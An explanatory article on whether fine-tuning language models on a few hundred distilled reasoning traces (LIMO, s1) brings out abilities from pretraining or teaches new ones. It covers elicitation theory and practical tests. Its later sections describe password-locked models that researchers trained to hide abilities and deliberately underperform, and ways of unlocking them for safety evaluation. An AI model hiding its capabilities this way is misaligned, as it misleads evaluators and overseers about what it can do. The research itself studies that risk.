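# Does fine-tuning on a few hundred reasoning traces elicit knowledge from pretraining or teach something new?

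## What does fine-tuning on a few hundred reasoning traces achieve?

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces trains a language model to solve hard problems by having it imitate long worked solutions. Early in 2025, two research groups reported that an ordinary chat model became strong at competition mathematics after training on very few such solutions, 817 in one case and 1,000 in the other. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether those examples taught the model something new or only brought out an ability it already had.

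### From next-token prediction to reasoning traces

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the function again. Training goes the other way: it takes text that already exists and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

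L = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is small when the model gave each actual token a high probability.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer trains the model to predict text, using trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. For example, the best way to predict the last line of a worked algebra problem is to do the algebra.

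Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes after pretraining and uses the same loss on questions paired with example responses, where usually only the response tokens count towards L. Developers commonly use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers a question instead of just continuing the text. In the debate over reasoning traces, "base model" means the model before the reasoning fine-tuning, and that model may already have had a lot of other tuning. Both of the 2025 results started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions.

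A reasoning trace is a long written solution that keeps the intermediate steps, the checks and the wrong turns. Here is a short invented one, for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. Wait, numbers like 15 and 30 are on both lists. There are 6 of those, so 53 − 6 = 47. Let me test that on a smaller range, 1 to 15. The same method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, but listing them gives 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, which is only 6. Something is off. Let me try another way and count in blocks of 15. Each block has 6 such numbers and six blocks reach 90, so that makes 36. From 91 to 100 there are five more (93, 95, 96, 99, 100), so the total is 41. The first method should have removed the 6 shared numbers twice, which gives 53 − 12 = 41. Both methods agree, so the answer is 41.

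A textbook would print only "33 + 20 − 12 = 41". Real traces are much longer than this one, often thousands of tokens.

People rarely write solutions this way, because careful authors delete their false starts, so the traces come from other models. Fine-tuning a student model on text written by a stronger teacher model is called distillation. Some teachers, such as DeepSeek's R1, learned to write long, self-correcting solutions through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. Both of the 2025 results used distillation, so whatever the student gained came from training on a more capable model's work.

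### LIMO and s1

The main test in both cases was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in the United States. There are two 15-question exams a year, so each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing adds almost nothing to a score. The other shared test, MATH500, has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty.

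*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has two versions with different results. The first, from February 2025, reported that fine-tuning on 817 examples raised accuracy from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. The second, which the project's code repository (GAIR-NLP's *LIMO*, 2025) dates to 30 July 2025, used a new dataset of 800 examples to train a new model, which scored 63.3% on AIME and 95.6% on MATH500. The revised paper also reports that fine-tuning the base model on only the best 400 examples raised its AIME accuracy to 57.5%.

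Ye and colleagues selected the 800 examples in their revised dataset from tens of millions of problems, drawn from collections of competition mathematics, AIME papers from before 2024, and Chinese school and university exercises. They removed every problem that a small mathematical model could solve within four attempts, then kept only the 2,125 that a stronger reasoning model solved in one to three of 32 attempts. Three reasoning models, including R1, wrote several solutions to each. Ye and colleagues scored these solutions by length (30%) and by their use of words such as "check" and "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%), and connectives such as "therefore" (25%). They fine-tuned a model on the top 800, going through the set 15 times in batches of 64, which comes to fewer than 200 updates of the weights.

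Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, worked independently and used a different teacher, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, and Gemini wrote a trace for each. More than half the questions came from NuminaMath, a collection of problems from mathematics websites. The rest included old AIME papers, science olympiads, 182 probability questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams and 23 brain-teasers of the kind that trading firms ask job applicants. After removing badly formatted items, the group dropped every question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or its 7-billion-weight version could answer. They then selected 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas, with a preference for long traces.

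The researchers kept incorrect solutions in the training data because they wanted it to capture a process of reasoning rather than a set of answers. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces to be correct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The resulting model, s1-32B, solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 8 for the base model. It solved 17 when the researchers also forced it to keep working after it tried to stop. A week after the release, they had R1 rewrite the traces for the same 1,000 questions. The model trained on these new traces, s1.1, solved 17 without being forced to continue.

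| Work | Examples | AIME 2024 (%), before and after | MATH500 (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, first version | 817 | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 |
| Ye and colleagues, revised version | 800 | 16.5 → 63.3 | 79.4 → 95.6 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, s1 | 1,000 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, s1 with forced longer thinking | 1,000 | 26.7 → 56.7 | 84.0 → 93.0 |
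| Muennighoff and colleagues, s1.1 | 1,000 | 26.7 → 56.7 | 84.0 → 94.4 |

The gains extended beyond mathematics. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Fine-tuning raised the score on it from 49.0% to 56.6% for s1 and from 48.0% to 70.7% for the revised LIMO model, even though LIMO's training set consisted of mathematics problems.

These scores are now out of date. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, where the top score was 98.13% in April 2026, has stopped accepting new models because the test no longer distinguishes between them. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

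### Why the results surprised people

Researchers had long known that a small set of examples could change a model's style, such as its tone or how closely it follows a format, but reasoning seemed to need far more data. Ye and colleagues write that earlier work trained models on tens of thousands of examples, often more than 100,000. They say this was because researchers believed that a model needs very many demonstrations to master multi-step deduction, and that supervised fine-tuning mostly makes it memorise them.

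They also tried the older approach, fine-tuning the same base model on 100,000 NuminaMath problems with conventional step-by-step solutions. This lowered its AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. The same base model reached 50.2% when fine-tuned on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 examples with solutions from R1. The NuminaMath comparison varies the kind of text as well as the quantity, since the NuminaMath solutions are not long self-checking traces. The OpenThoughts comparison is fairer, and the gap there is much narrower.

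No one showed that a small set beats a large one in general. Muennighoff and colleagues report that a model trained on 17,000 distilled examples scored 63.3% on AIME, while DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%. They call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match that. We need to explain why the first thousand examples, or the first four hundred, produced so much of the improvement.

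### How far to trust a test of 30 problems

AIME scores are imprecise. The base model that both groups started from scored 26.7% in one paper, which used a single answer to each problem, and 16.5% in the other, which averaged over several sampled answers. The *s1* paper lists the 800,000-example model at 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could shift noticeably between runs even with the same settings and no deliberate randomness. Two runs would match for thousands of tokens, then differ in one token because of a tiny numerical discrepancy and end in different answers.

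*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested a range of small reasoning models and reported that their scores on the 2024 AIME varied by roughly 3 to 8 points between runs. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) called it questionable to compare single-run accuracy on so few questions. By that standard, a difference of one or two problems is very weak evidence that one training set is better than another. For example, when Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 of their examples, the model solved one more AIME problem than it had with 1,000, but their 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

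The jump is much larger than the noise. It is about 7 problems out of 30 for s1 and about 12 for the first LIMO model, and scores on MATH500, where one problem counts for only 0.2 points, also rose in both papers. The exact size of the jump is less certain. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after both models were released, the first LIMO model scored 44.6% and s1 only 26.7%, half its score on the 2024 exam. Part of that drop may be due to a harder exam, since the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* found that most models did substantially worse on the 2025 problems than on those of most other years. But s1.1, which was fine-tuned on the same questions with a different teacher's traces, scored 50.0% on the 2025 exam, so the choice of teacher evidently matters too.

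### Two explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning elicits an ability the base model had already acquired in pretraining. On this account, the model seldom used it because nothing prompted it to work through a problem at length, and the examples made the ability reliable. Both groups lean toward this explanation. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the model saw large amounts of reasoning during pretraining and that their fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Ye and colleagues built their paper around a similar hypothesis.

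The other explanation is that the model learned something new. The traces came from stronger models and may have taught the student mathematics it lacked, or a procedure for checking, backing up and trying again that the teacher had acquired through its own training. Although the s1 set has only a thousand examples, the traces are long. They total more than three million tokens, and the model trained on them several times.

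Either account predicts that the scores will rise after fine-tuning, so the rise alone does not settle which of them is right.

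## What does the elicitation hypothesis claim?

The idea that fine-tuning brings out what a model learned in pretraining is older than reasoning traces. Researchers proposed it in 2023 to explain why a few examples could turn a raw text predictor into a decent chat assistant, and others applied it to mathematics in 2025. The idea changed along the way, so two people who both say that fine-tuning "only elicits" an ability may still disagree about whether the model learned anything.

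### Chat assistants: LIMA and URIAL

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, named the idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means tuning a model to respond as a helpful assistant. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The web contains rants, recipes, advertisements and patient answers to questions, and a pretrained model can imitate all of them. On this view, tuning gets it to stick to the patient answers. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

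To test this, Zhou and colleagues made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA, a purely pretrained model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples. They picked 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants, and judged LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Bard's in 58%. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

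A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on elicitation. The 1,000 examples were all single-turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. They argue that 30 dialogues are too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the model must have learned it in pretraining.

These results are old, since the rival chatbots date from April 2023, but how Zhou and colleagues measured success matters more than their age. Crowd workers chose the answer they preferred, and they can prefer a fluent, well-organised answer even when it contains a mistake.

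Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got similar behaviour without changing the weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens, before the user's question and has a purely pretrained model continue the text. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With URIAL, the pretrained Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for its official chat version. So a prompt could replace tuning, but only when the pretrained model was good enough.

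Lin and colleagues also compared models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 questions and checked how highly the pretrained version ranked each token the chat version chose. That token was the pretrained model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models mostly disagreed on words that set the tone or organise the answer, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However". Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But at each position the pretrained model was continuing text that the chat model had already written. The comparison shows that the pretrained model could continue a good answer, which is easier than producing one from the start.

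This was also a result about chat. Lin and colleagues say that coding and mathematics may still need tuning.

### Why reasoning is harder to copy than style

A few examples can plausibly teach a model to begin an answer in a chat format, and the format is easy to keep up from there. Lin and colleagues found that a pretrained model and its chat version differed most in the first few tokens of an answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice was usually among the pretrained model's top five candidates for the next token.

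A correct proof needs many right steps. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole solution is then correct with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, that probability rises to about 61%. A thousand worked solutions cannot supply those 50 steps for a problem the model has never seen, so the model has to produce them itself.

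The same arithmetic offers some support for elicitation. A modest gain in reliability at each step turns an 8% success rate into 61%, so a large jump in test scores doesn't have to mean the model learned much. A bad step in a real solution also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because a model that checks its work can catch the mistake and go back. If the examples only made the model check more often, the score could still rise a lot.

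### The LIMO hypothesis

Ye and colleagues, who include LIMA co-author Pengfei Liu, describe LIMO as an extension of LIMA to reasoning. They acknowledge that the lesson from chat might not apply to reasoning, which can require much more computation, so they changed the hypothesis. LIMA's examples show the model what an answer should look like, whereas LIMO's are supposed to show it how to use what it knows over many steps.

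According to the LIMO hypothesis, a few demonstrations can produce sophisticated reasoning if pretraining covered the subject thoroughly enough to give the model the knowledge the problems require, and if the demonstrations break hard problems into explicit, detailed steps. Ye and colleagues say such demonstrations serve as "cognitive templates".

Together these conditions determine what Ye and colleagues call the elicitation threshold, which is roughly how much demonstration a model needs to bring out the reasoning. They say the threshold depends on the completeness of the model's knowledge and the quality of the examples, not on the difficulty of the task. This implies that olympiad problems need no more examples than school exercises, provided the model knows the relevant mathematics equally well. Ye and colleagues leave open the smallest number of examples that would work.

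They also give two reasons why this became possible only recently. The first is that pretraining now includes far more mathematics. They say Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. The second is that models can now write very long answers, which gives them room to apply what they know one step at a time.

The first version of the paper extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning, which Ye and colleagues treat as a search for the same kind of traces that they selected for their dataset. On this reading, training a model like R1 finds, by trial and error, text that brings out a latent ability, and LIMO simply fine-tunes another model on such text. This is possible, but LIMO's results can't establish it, because reinforcement learning may have taught the teacher models new skills as well as bringing out latent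 ones.

The hypothesis may also be impossible to refute unless researchers measure what a model knows before they fine-tune it and use that to predict the gain. Otherwise, if 800 examples fail to improve a model, a defender can always say that the model's knowledge was incomplete or the examples were poor.

### Lambert's broader version

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training open language models, applies the idea to everything developers do after the bulk of pretraining. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), he describes that work as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year adjusting the aerodynamics. The best teams gain more from those adjustments than from the next year's chassis. His example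 is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

That example is weaker evidence than it looks because Lambert counts mid-training as part of post-training. In mid-training, developers continue training the model to predict text, but on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data that often includes a lot of mathematics and worked solutions. A model could easily learn new things at that stage.

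Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis another name for the same theory, but thinks LIMA reached it "for the wrong reasons". A few thousand examples can improve a model's scores on chat evaluations, but those gains often don't carry over to harder tasks. Lambert has similar doubts about LIMO's emphasis on small datasets. One can therefore believe in elicitation without believing that less data is better. Lambert also rejects the word "superficial", and sees long reasoning as a behaviour that underlies style. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests.

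The main rival view is that post-training teaches specific skills. Its supporters can point to two results. A model trained on the OpenMathInstruct 2 dataset kept improving at mathematics up to 14.3 million examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found steady gains from more data and called that hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Lambert replies that most of the OpenMathInstruct gain comes early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now beats supervised training on millions of examples. But reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can involve a great deal of training, since the model makes many scored attempts at each one.

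Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills. But it is hard to know when skills are entirely new, and Lambert considers it "often safer to assume the model has seen them at pretraining". That is a sensible rule for deciding how to spend a training budget, but it is not evidence about what the model learned, because it assumes the answer.

*LIMA* and LIMO both credit pretraining with the substance of a model's answers. The more recent *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), which reports experiments on a base model with 1 billion weights, argues that a minimal amount of supervised fine-tuning teaches the form of a reasoned answer and that reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning itself. This agrees with the elicitation view of supervised examples, but leaves open whether the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from pretraining, as Lambert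 believes.

### Three claims under one name

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Supporters count it as evidence when a few examples, changes to a few weights, or a prompt are enough to adapt a model to a task. Critics assume that a model with the relevant knowledge should reach its best score almost at once, so they object when more training keeps helping. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose defining the hypothesis by how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task.

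The weakest claim is that fine-tuning adds no new facts. In the earlier example of counting multiples of 3 and 5, this would mean that the base model's weights already contain the rule for counting overlapping sets. The model may still learn from the traces how to use that rule.

A stronger claim is that fine-tuning adds no new reasoning operations. An operation is something the model does with its facts, such as splitting a problem into cases or testing a formula on a smaller range. If so, the base model could already do these things and learned from the traces only when to do them.

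The strongest claim is that fine-tuning doesn't let the model solve any new problems. The base model would already reach the right answer by sound reasoning in some of its attempts, however few, and fine-tuning would only make those attempts more common.

| Claim | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts | The base model can state the theorems that the tuned model uses. Traces with wrong answers still help. A base model that knows less mathematics gains less. | The tuned model relies on facts from the traces that the base model cannot produce. |
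| No new operations | The base model sometimes checks its work and changes approach before any fine-tuning. A prompt, or a small push to its internal activations, makes it do so more often. Fine-tuning mostly affects the points where a solution changes direction. | The tuned model performs an operation that no prompt can draw out of the base model. |
| No new reach | With enough attempts, the base model solves every problem that the tuned model solves, and the gap between them closes as the attempts increase. | The tuned model reliably solves problems that the base model never solves in a very large number of attempts. |

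The claim about reach means little without a limit on the number of attempts. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guesses at random has about a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 tries, even though it can't do the mathematics. A fair test has to set a limit and examine the reasoning as well as the final answer.

The proponents don't all make the same claim. In *LIMA*, "knowledge and capabilities" covers both facts and operations, though "almost" means there may be exceptions. The conditions in the LIMO hypothesis strictly require only that the model already have the facts. Ye and colleagues also mention the model's "inherent reasoning capabilities", which suggests that it already had the operations too, but elsewhere they say that it learns from the examples to assemble its reasoning into coherent chains. Lambert's latent behaviours are operations,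 and Lambert allows that post-training sometimes adds new ones.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. A model might know every fact and operation that a problem requires and still never chain fifty of them together without a mistake. If fine-tuning teaches it to keep going and check each result, it will solve problems it could not solve before, without having learned a new fact or operation. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge without making new problems solvable. For example, a trace might teach the model a theorem it had never encountered, which gives it a shorter route to answers it could already reach.

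## What separates elicitation from new learning?

Whether the base model could already produce the right response doesn't separate elicitation from new learning, because a language model can produce almost anything. It computes its next-token probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. So every finite text has a nonzero probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. Even a model with random weights has some chance of writing out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

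The probability of one exact text is also a poor measure of whether a model can answer a question. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 80%, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, even if the model often writes similar solutions. We need the total probability of all the responses that would count as correct. Wu and colleagues call this s, the chance that a single attempt at a question passes the checker, and count the question as accessible if s is above some threshold ε. In n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. To say that a model "can" answer a question, we therefore have to choose a threshold or a number of attempts.

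A test for elicitation also has to limit what the prompt can contain. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model exhibits a capability if it performs the task well, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

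### Accessible support and the reweighting formula

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, training and departure from the base model. Fine-tuning elicits a capability if it makes behaviour inside that set more reliable, and creates one if it changes the set. They offer this as a diagnostic idea, with no single correct way to measure it.

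Their formal argument starts from p₀(y|x), the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x. Training assigns each response an energy E(x, y), which is low for the responses it favours. The new distribution q should have a low average energy but stay close to the base model, so it minimises

average of E(x, y) under q + β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

KL is the average of log(q/p₀) over responses drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of moving. Minimising this sum, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

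q*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(−E(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its energy. In reinforcement learning the energy is minus the reward R, so the factor is exp(R/β).

Suppose the base model gives a particular wrong response half the time and a correct one once in a million attempts. For a correct response a and a wrong response b, the formula gives

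log [q*(a)/q*(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + (R_a − R_b)/β.

The first term on the right is log(0.000002), or about −13.1, so the correct response becomes more likely than the wrong one only if the reward gap is larger than 13.1β. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the gap is 1. With β = 0.1 the gap would have to be larger than 1.31, so the correct response ends up about 23 times less likely than the wrong one. With β = 0.05 a gap of 0.66 is enough, and the correct response ends up about 970 times more likely. A modest change in β can turn a response that almost never appears into the usual one, and someone looking only at test scores could easily mistake that for a new ability.

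By this formula, rarity is not much of an obstacle, since a one-in-a-billion response needs a gap of 20β, only about half as much again as a one-in-a-million response. In practice, though, training has to find a response before it can reward it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the expected number of attempts is one divided by the response's probability, or a million attempts for a one-in-a-million response. With right-or-wrong rewards, a basic reinforcement learning method gets no signal from a batch without a correct response. If it tries the problem 32 times, it has about a 0.003% chance of seeing one, so the sampling budget can run out long before the size of the reward matters.

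Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if we set the energy to −β log(p_demo/p₀), where p_demo is the distribution of the example responses. The p₀ terms then cancel, and q* equals p_demo. But the energy diverges if the examples include a response whose probability under the base model approaches zero. If that probability is exactly zero, multiplying it by any finite factor still gives zero. Li and Liu treat this breakdown as the boundary between elicitation and creation.

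The boundary at p₀ = 0 is awkward to use because softmax keeps a real model's p₀ above zero. Also, whatever distribution training produces, we can work backwards to an energy that would have turned p₀ into it, which is how Li and Liu get the energy for supervised fine-tuning. So describing a change as reweighting doesn't show that it was elicitation. We need the limits on sampling and training to show that.

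### Four regimes

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes. They call the easiest one "demonstration-covered elicitation". In this regime, the base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, the training examples contain plenty of it, and training makes it more consistent. Much of instruction-following, formatting and style falls into this regime.

In tail reweighting, the base model rarely produces good responses, but some appear with enough sampling. Training can raise scores sharply, so tail reweighting is easy to mistake for creation. The evidence for tail reweighting is that the base model succeeds when given more attempts. Reinforcement learning can beat supervised fine-tuning here just by selecting the rare successes, and Li and Liu say a fairer comparison would fine-tune on those same successes.

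Barrier-crossing discovery involves a chain of unlikely steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each one. It will write the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, on average. But a search program that can recognise a good step, keep it and continue from there needs about ten attempts per step, or a hundred in total. Rewards for intermediate steps can help similarly, and tools can bring in information that the model doesn't have.

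In the last regime, the unsupported one, the base model gives the behaviour no probability. If the training examples don't contain the behaviour either, supervised fine-tuning can't teach it, and reinforcement learning can't reward it because the model never produces it. To learn it, the model would need new data, a different architecture or more pretraining.

Some researchers believe that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, since checking an answer is often easier than writing a good solution, and training may find strategies that nobody has demonstrated. Li and Liu accept that this happens but attribute it to the search and feedback around the rewards, and they class the strongest cases as barrier-crossing. That is reasonable, though a barrier is not so different from a tail. In the ten-step example, the complete solution is also a very rare response, and it is reachable because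 its parts are common.

### Why a teacher's traces are a hard case

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces doesn't fit neatly into any of these regimes. It only trains the student to imitate text, using the same loss wherever the text came from. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts can only strengthen what the model already produces in those attempts. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the text, so even a trace that the student would write once in 10⁵⁰ attempts is a usable training example.

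Li and Liu say that the limits of supervised fine-tuning depend on the demonstrations the model imitates. They cite LIMO as evidence that good enough demonstrations may pass on behaviour the student would not have produced by itself. Ye and colleagues, however, present LIMO as a case of elicitation.

One possible test of whether fine-tuning elicits knowledge or teaches it is to measure how well the student model predicts the traces. This is usually measured by perplexity, which is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty and rises as its predictions get worse. Wu and colleagues measured it on the 2024 AIME for a student with 1.5 billion weights. On problems that neither this student nor a version trained further with reinforcement learning could solve, the student's perplexity was 1.82 for traces from R1 and 8.76 for traces from Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity was probably lower for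 the R1 traces because DeepSeek had already distilled this student from R1, so we would have to measure it before any distillation.

Even then, an average can hide the few tokens that matter. For example, if the student gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token trace a probability of 90% each and the other ten a probability of one in a thousand each, the perplexity is only about 1.2, yet the student would choose all ten of those tokens about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The trace has supplied a way of working if those tokens form phrases like "let me try another way", or a fact if they introduce a theorem.

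### Five practical tests

Researchers use several tests to tell elicitation from new learning, and each of them can go wrong in both directions.

| Test | Result that points to elicitation | How it can suggest elicitation wrongly | How it can miss a latent ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | A handful of examples produces most of the gain. | The examples are long and come from a stronger model. | Each example contains very little, such as a one-letter answer. |
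| Few weights | Training a tiny part of the model is enough. | A few numbers can still store something new and simple. | The part chosen for training has little effect on the behaviour. |
| Repeated sampling | The base model sometimes succeeds. | It guessed, or reached the right answer by bad reasoning. | There were too few attempts, or the model used the wrong format. |
| Steering without training | A prompt or a push to the activations produces the behaviour. | The prompt or push supplies the ability. | Nobody has found the right prompt or direction. |
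| Bits absorbed | The model takes in little information from the examples. | A small amount of information can still be new. | Learning the answer format adds to the total. |

To check the few-examples test, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid models' abilities by training each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, required a few hundred. They suggest that a complete written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice label and harder to memorise. If so, the number of examples is a poor unit of measurement.

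This experiment shows that a few examples can bring out an existing ability. The argument from LIMO and s1 requires that a few examples work only if the ability already exists, which the experiment does not show. The hidden abilities may also have been unusually easy to recover, because the researchers had trained the models to display them whenever the password was present. In a toy task with much smaller models, unlocking an ability took two to four times as much data when it had been hidden from the start of training.

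*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how one example can have a large effect. Suppose a learner is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules, and an example fits only one of them. That example removes 10 bits of uncertainty, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, even if its label is only "yes" or "no". A pretrained model may be in a similar position if it already has the relevant abilities and only needs to identify which one the task requires. This explanation assumes that the right rule is already among the candidates, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

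In the few-weights test, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the missing performance, according to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). A hundred 16-bit weights take up 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That seems too little to store a branch of mathematics, but it might be enough for a simple habit such as checking more often.

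Repeated sampling tests the base model for the ability directly, but a failure is not conclusive. If a model fails all of 8,192 attempts at a problem, Wu and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. More attempts would tighten this bound but also make lucky guesses more likely.

Steering a model, which means intervening on its internal representations, can reveal an ability before ordinary prompts do. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image-generating models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested whether they could draw small blue ones. For part of training, the models failed when given the normal input but succeeded when steered.

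These were toy models. Failing to steer a model also proves much less. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, also hid abilities behind passwords. Fine-tuning recovered them best, while steering the activations was ineffective even though the abilities were there. A successful steering vector can also mislead if researchers derive it from a fine-tuned model, because it may bring in some of what the fine-tuning taught, much like the dictionary in the prompt.

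Measuring how much information a model absorbs from its examples could put elicitation and teaching on a common scale. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. But Donoway and colleagues caution that their measure depends on the training method and doesn't show how a model's predictions improved. Using few examples, changing few weights and absorbing few bits are also all signs of a small change, so they could mislead us for the same reason. The case for elicitation would be more convincing if sampling or steering the base model also revealed the ability.

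### A matter of degree, or a line worth drawing?

All five tests return a quantity, and it isn't obvious what value should separate elicitation from new learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how little information, for how good a score, should count as superficial, and they study the trade-off between the two without choosing a cut-off. Theory also suggests that the difference is one of degree. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the probability a pretrained model places on good responses as necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed, and that probability can take any value from zero to one.

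The same result can also count as elicitation or new learning depending on the threshold chosen. Wu and colleagues show that when training follows the reweighting formula with right-or-wrong rewards, it multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor. The correct responses keep the same proportions relative to each other, so nothing about the solutions is new. But training did make the one-in-a-million response from the earlier example common, which counts as creating a capability if the threshold for "accessible" is one in a thousand and as eliciting one if it is one in ten million.

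Training in rounds makes the distinction even harder to draw. Huang and colleagues study methods that use the latest model as the new reference point after each round, so that many small reweightings add up to a large one. Each round might count as elicitation from the previous model, even though the final model differs greatly from the original. The original model still matters. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the amount of sampling some of these methods need depends on how readily the original model produced the best responses.

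Drawing a line is still useful in practice because a test may not distinguish an ability that a model has but doesn't show from one it lacks. Donoway and colleagues argue that the difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes a larger and more predictable amount of information. Suppose two models fail a test of whether they can help someone make a weapon. If ten examples would be enough to make one of them pass, its developer needs to know that before releasing it. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes discovered latent abilities long after a model's release.

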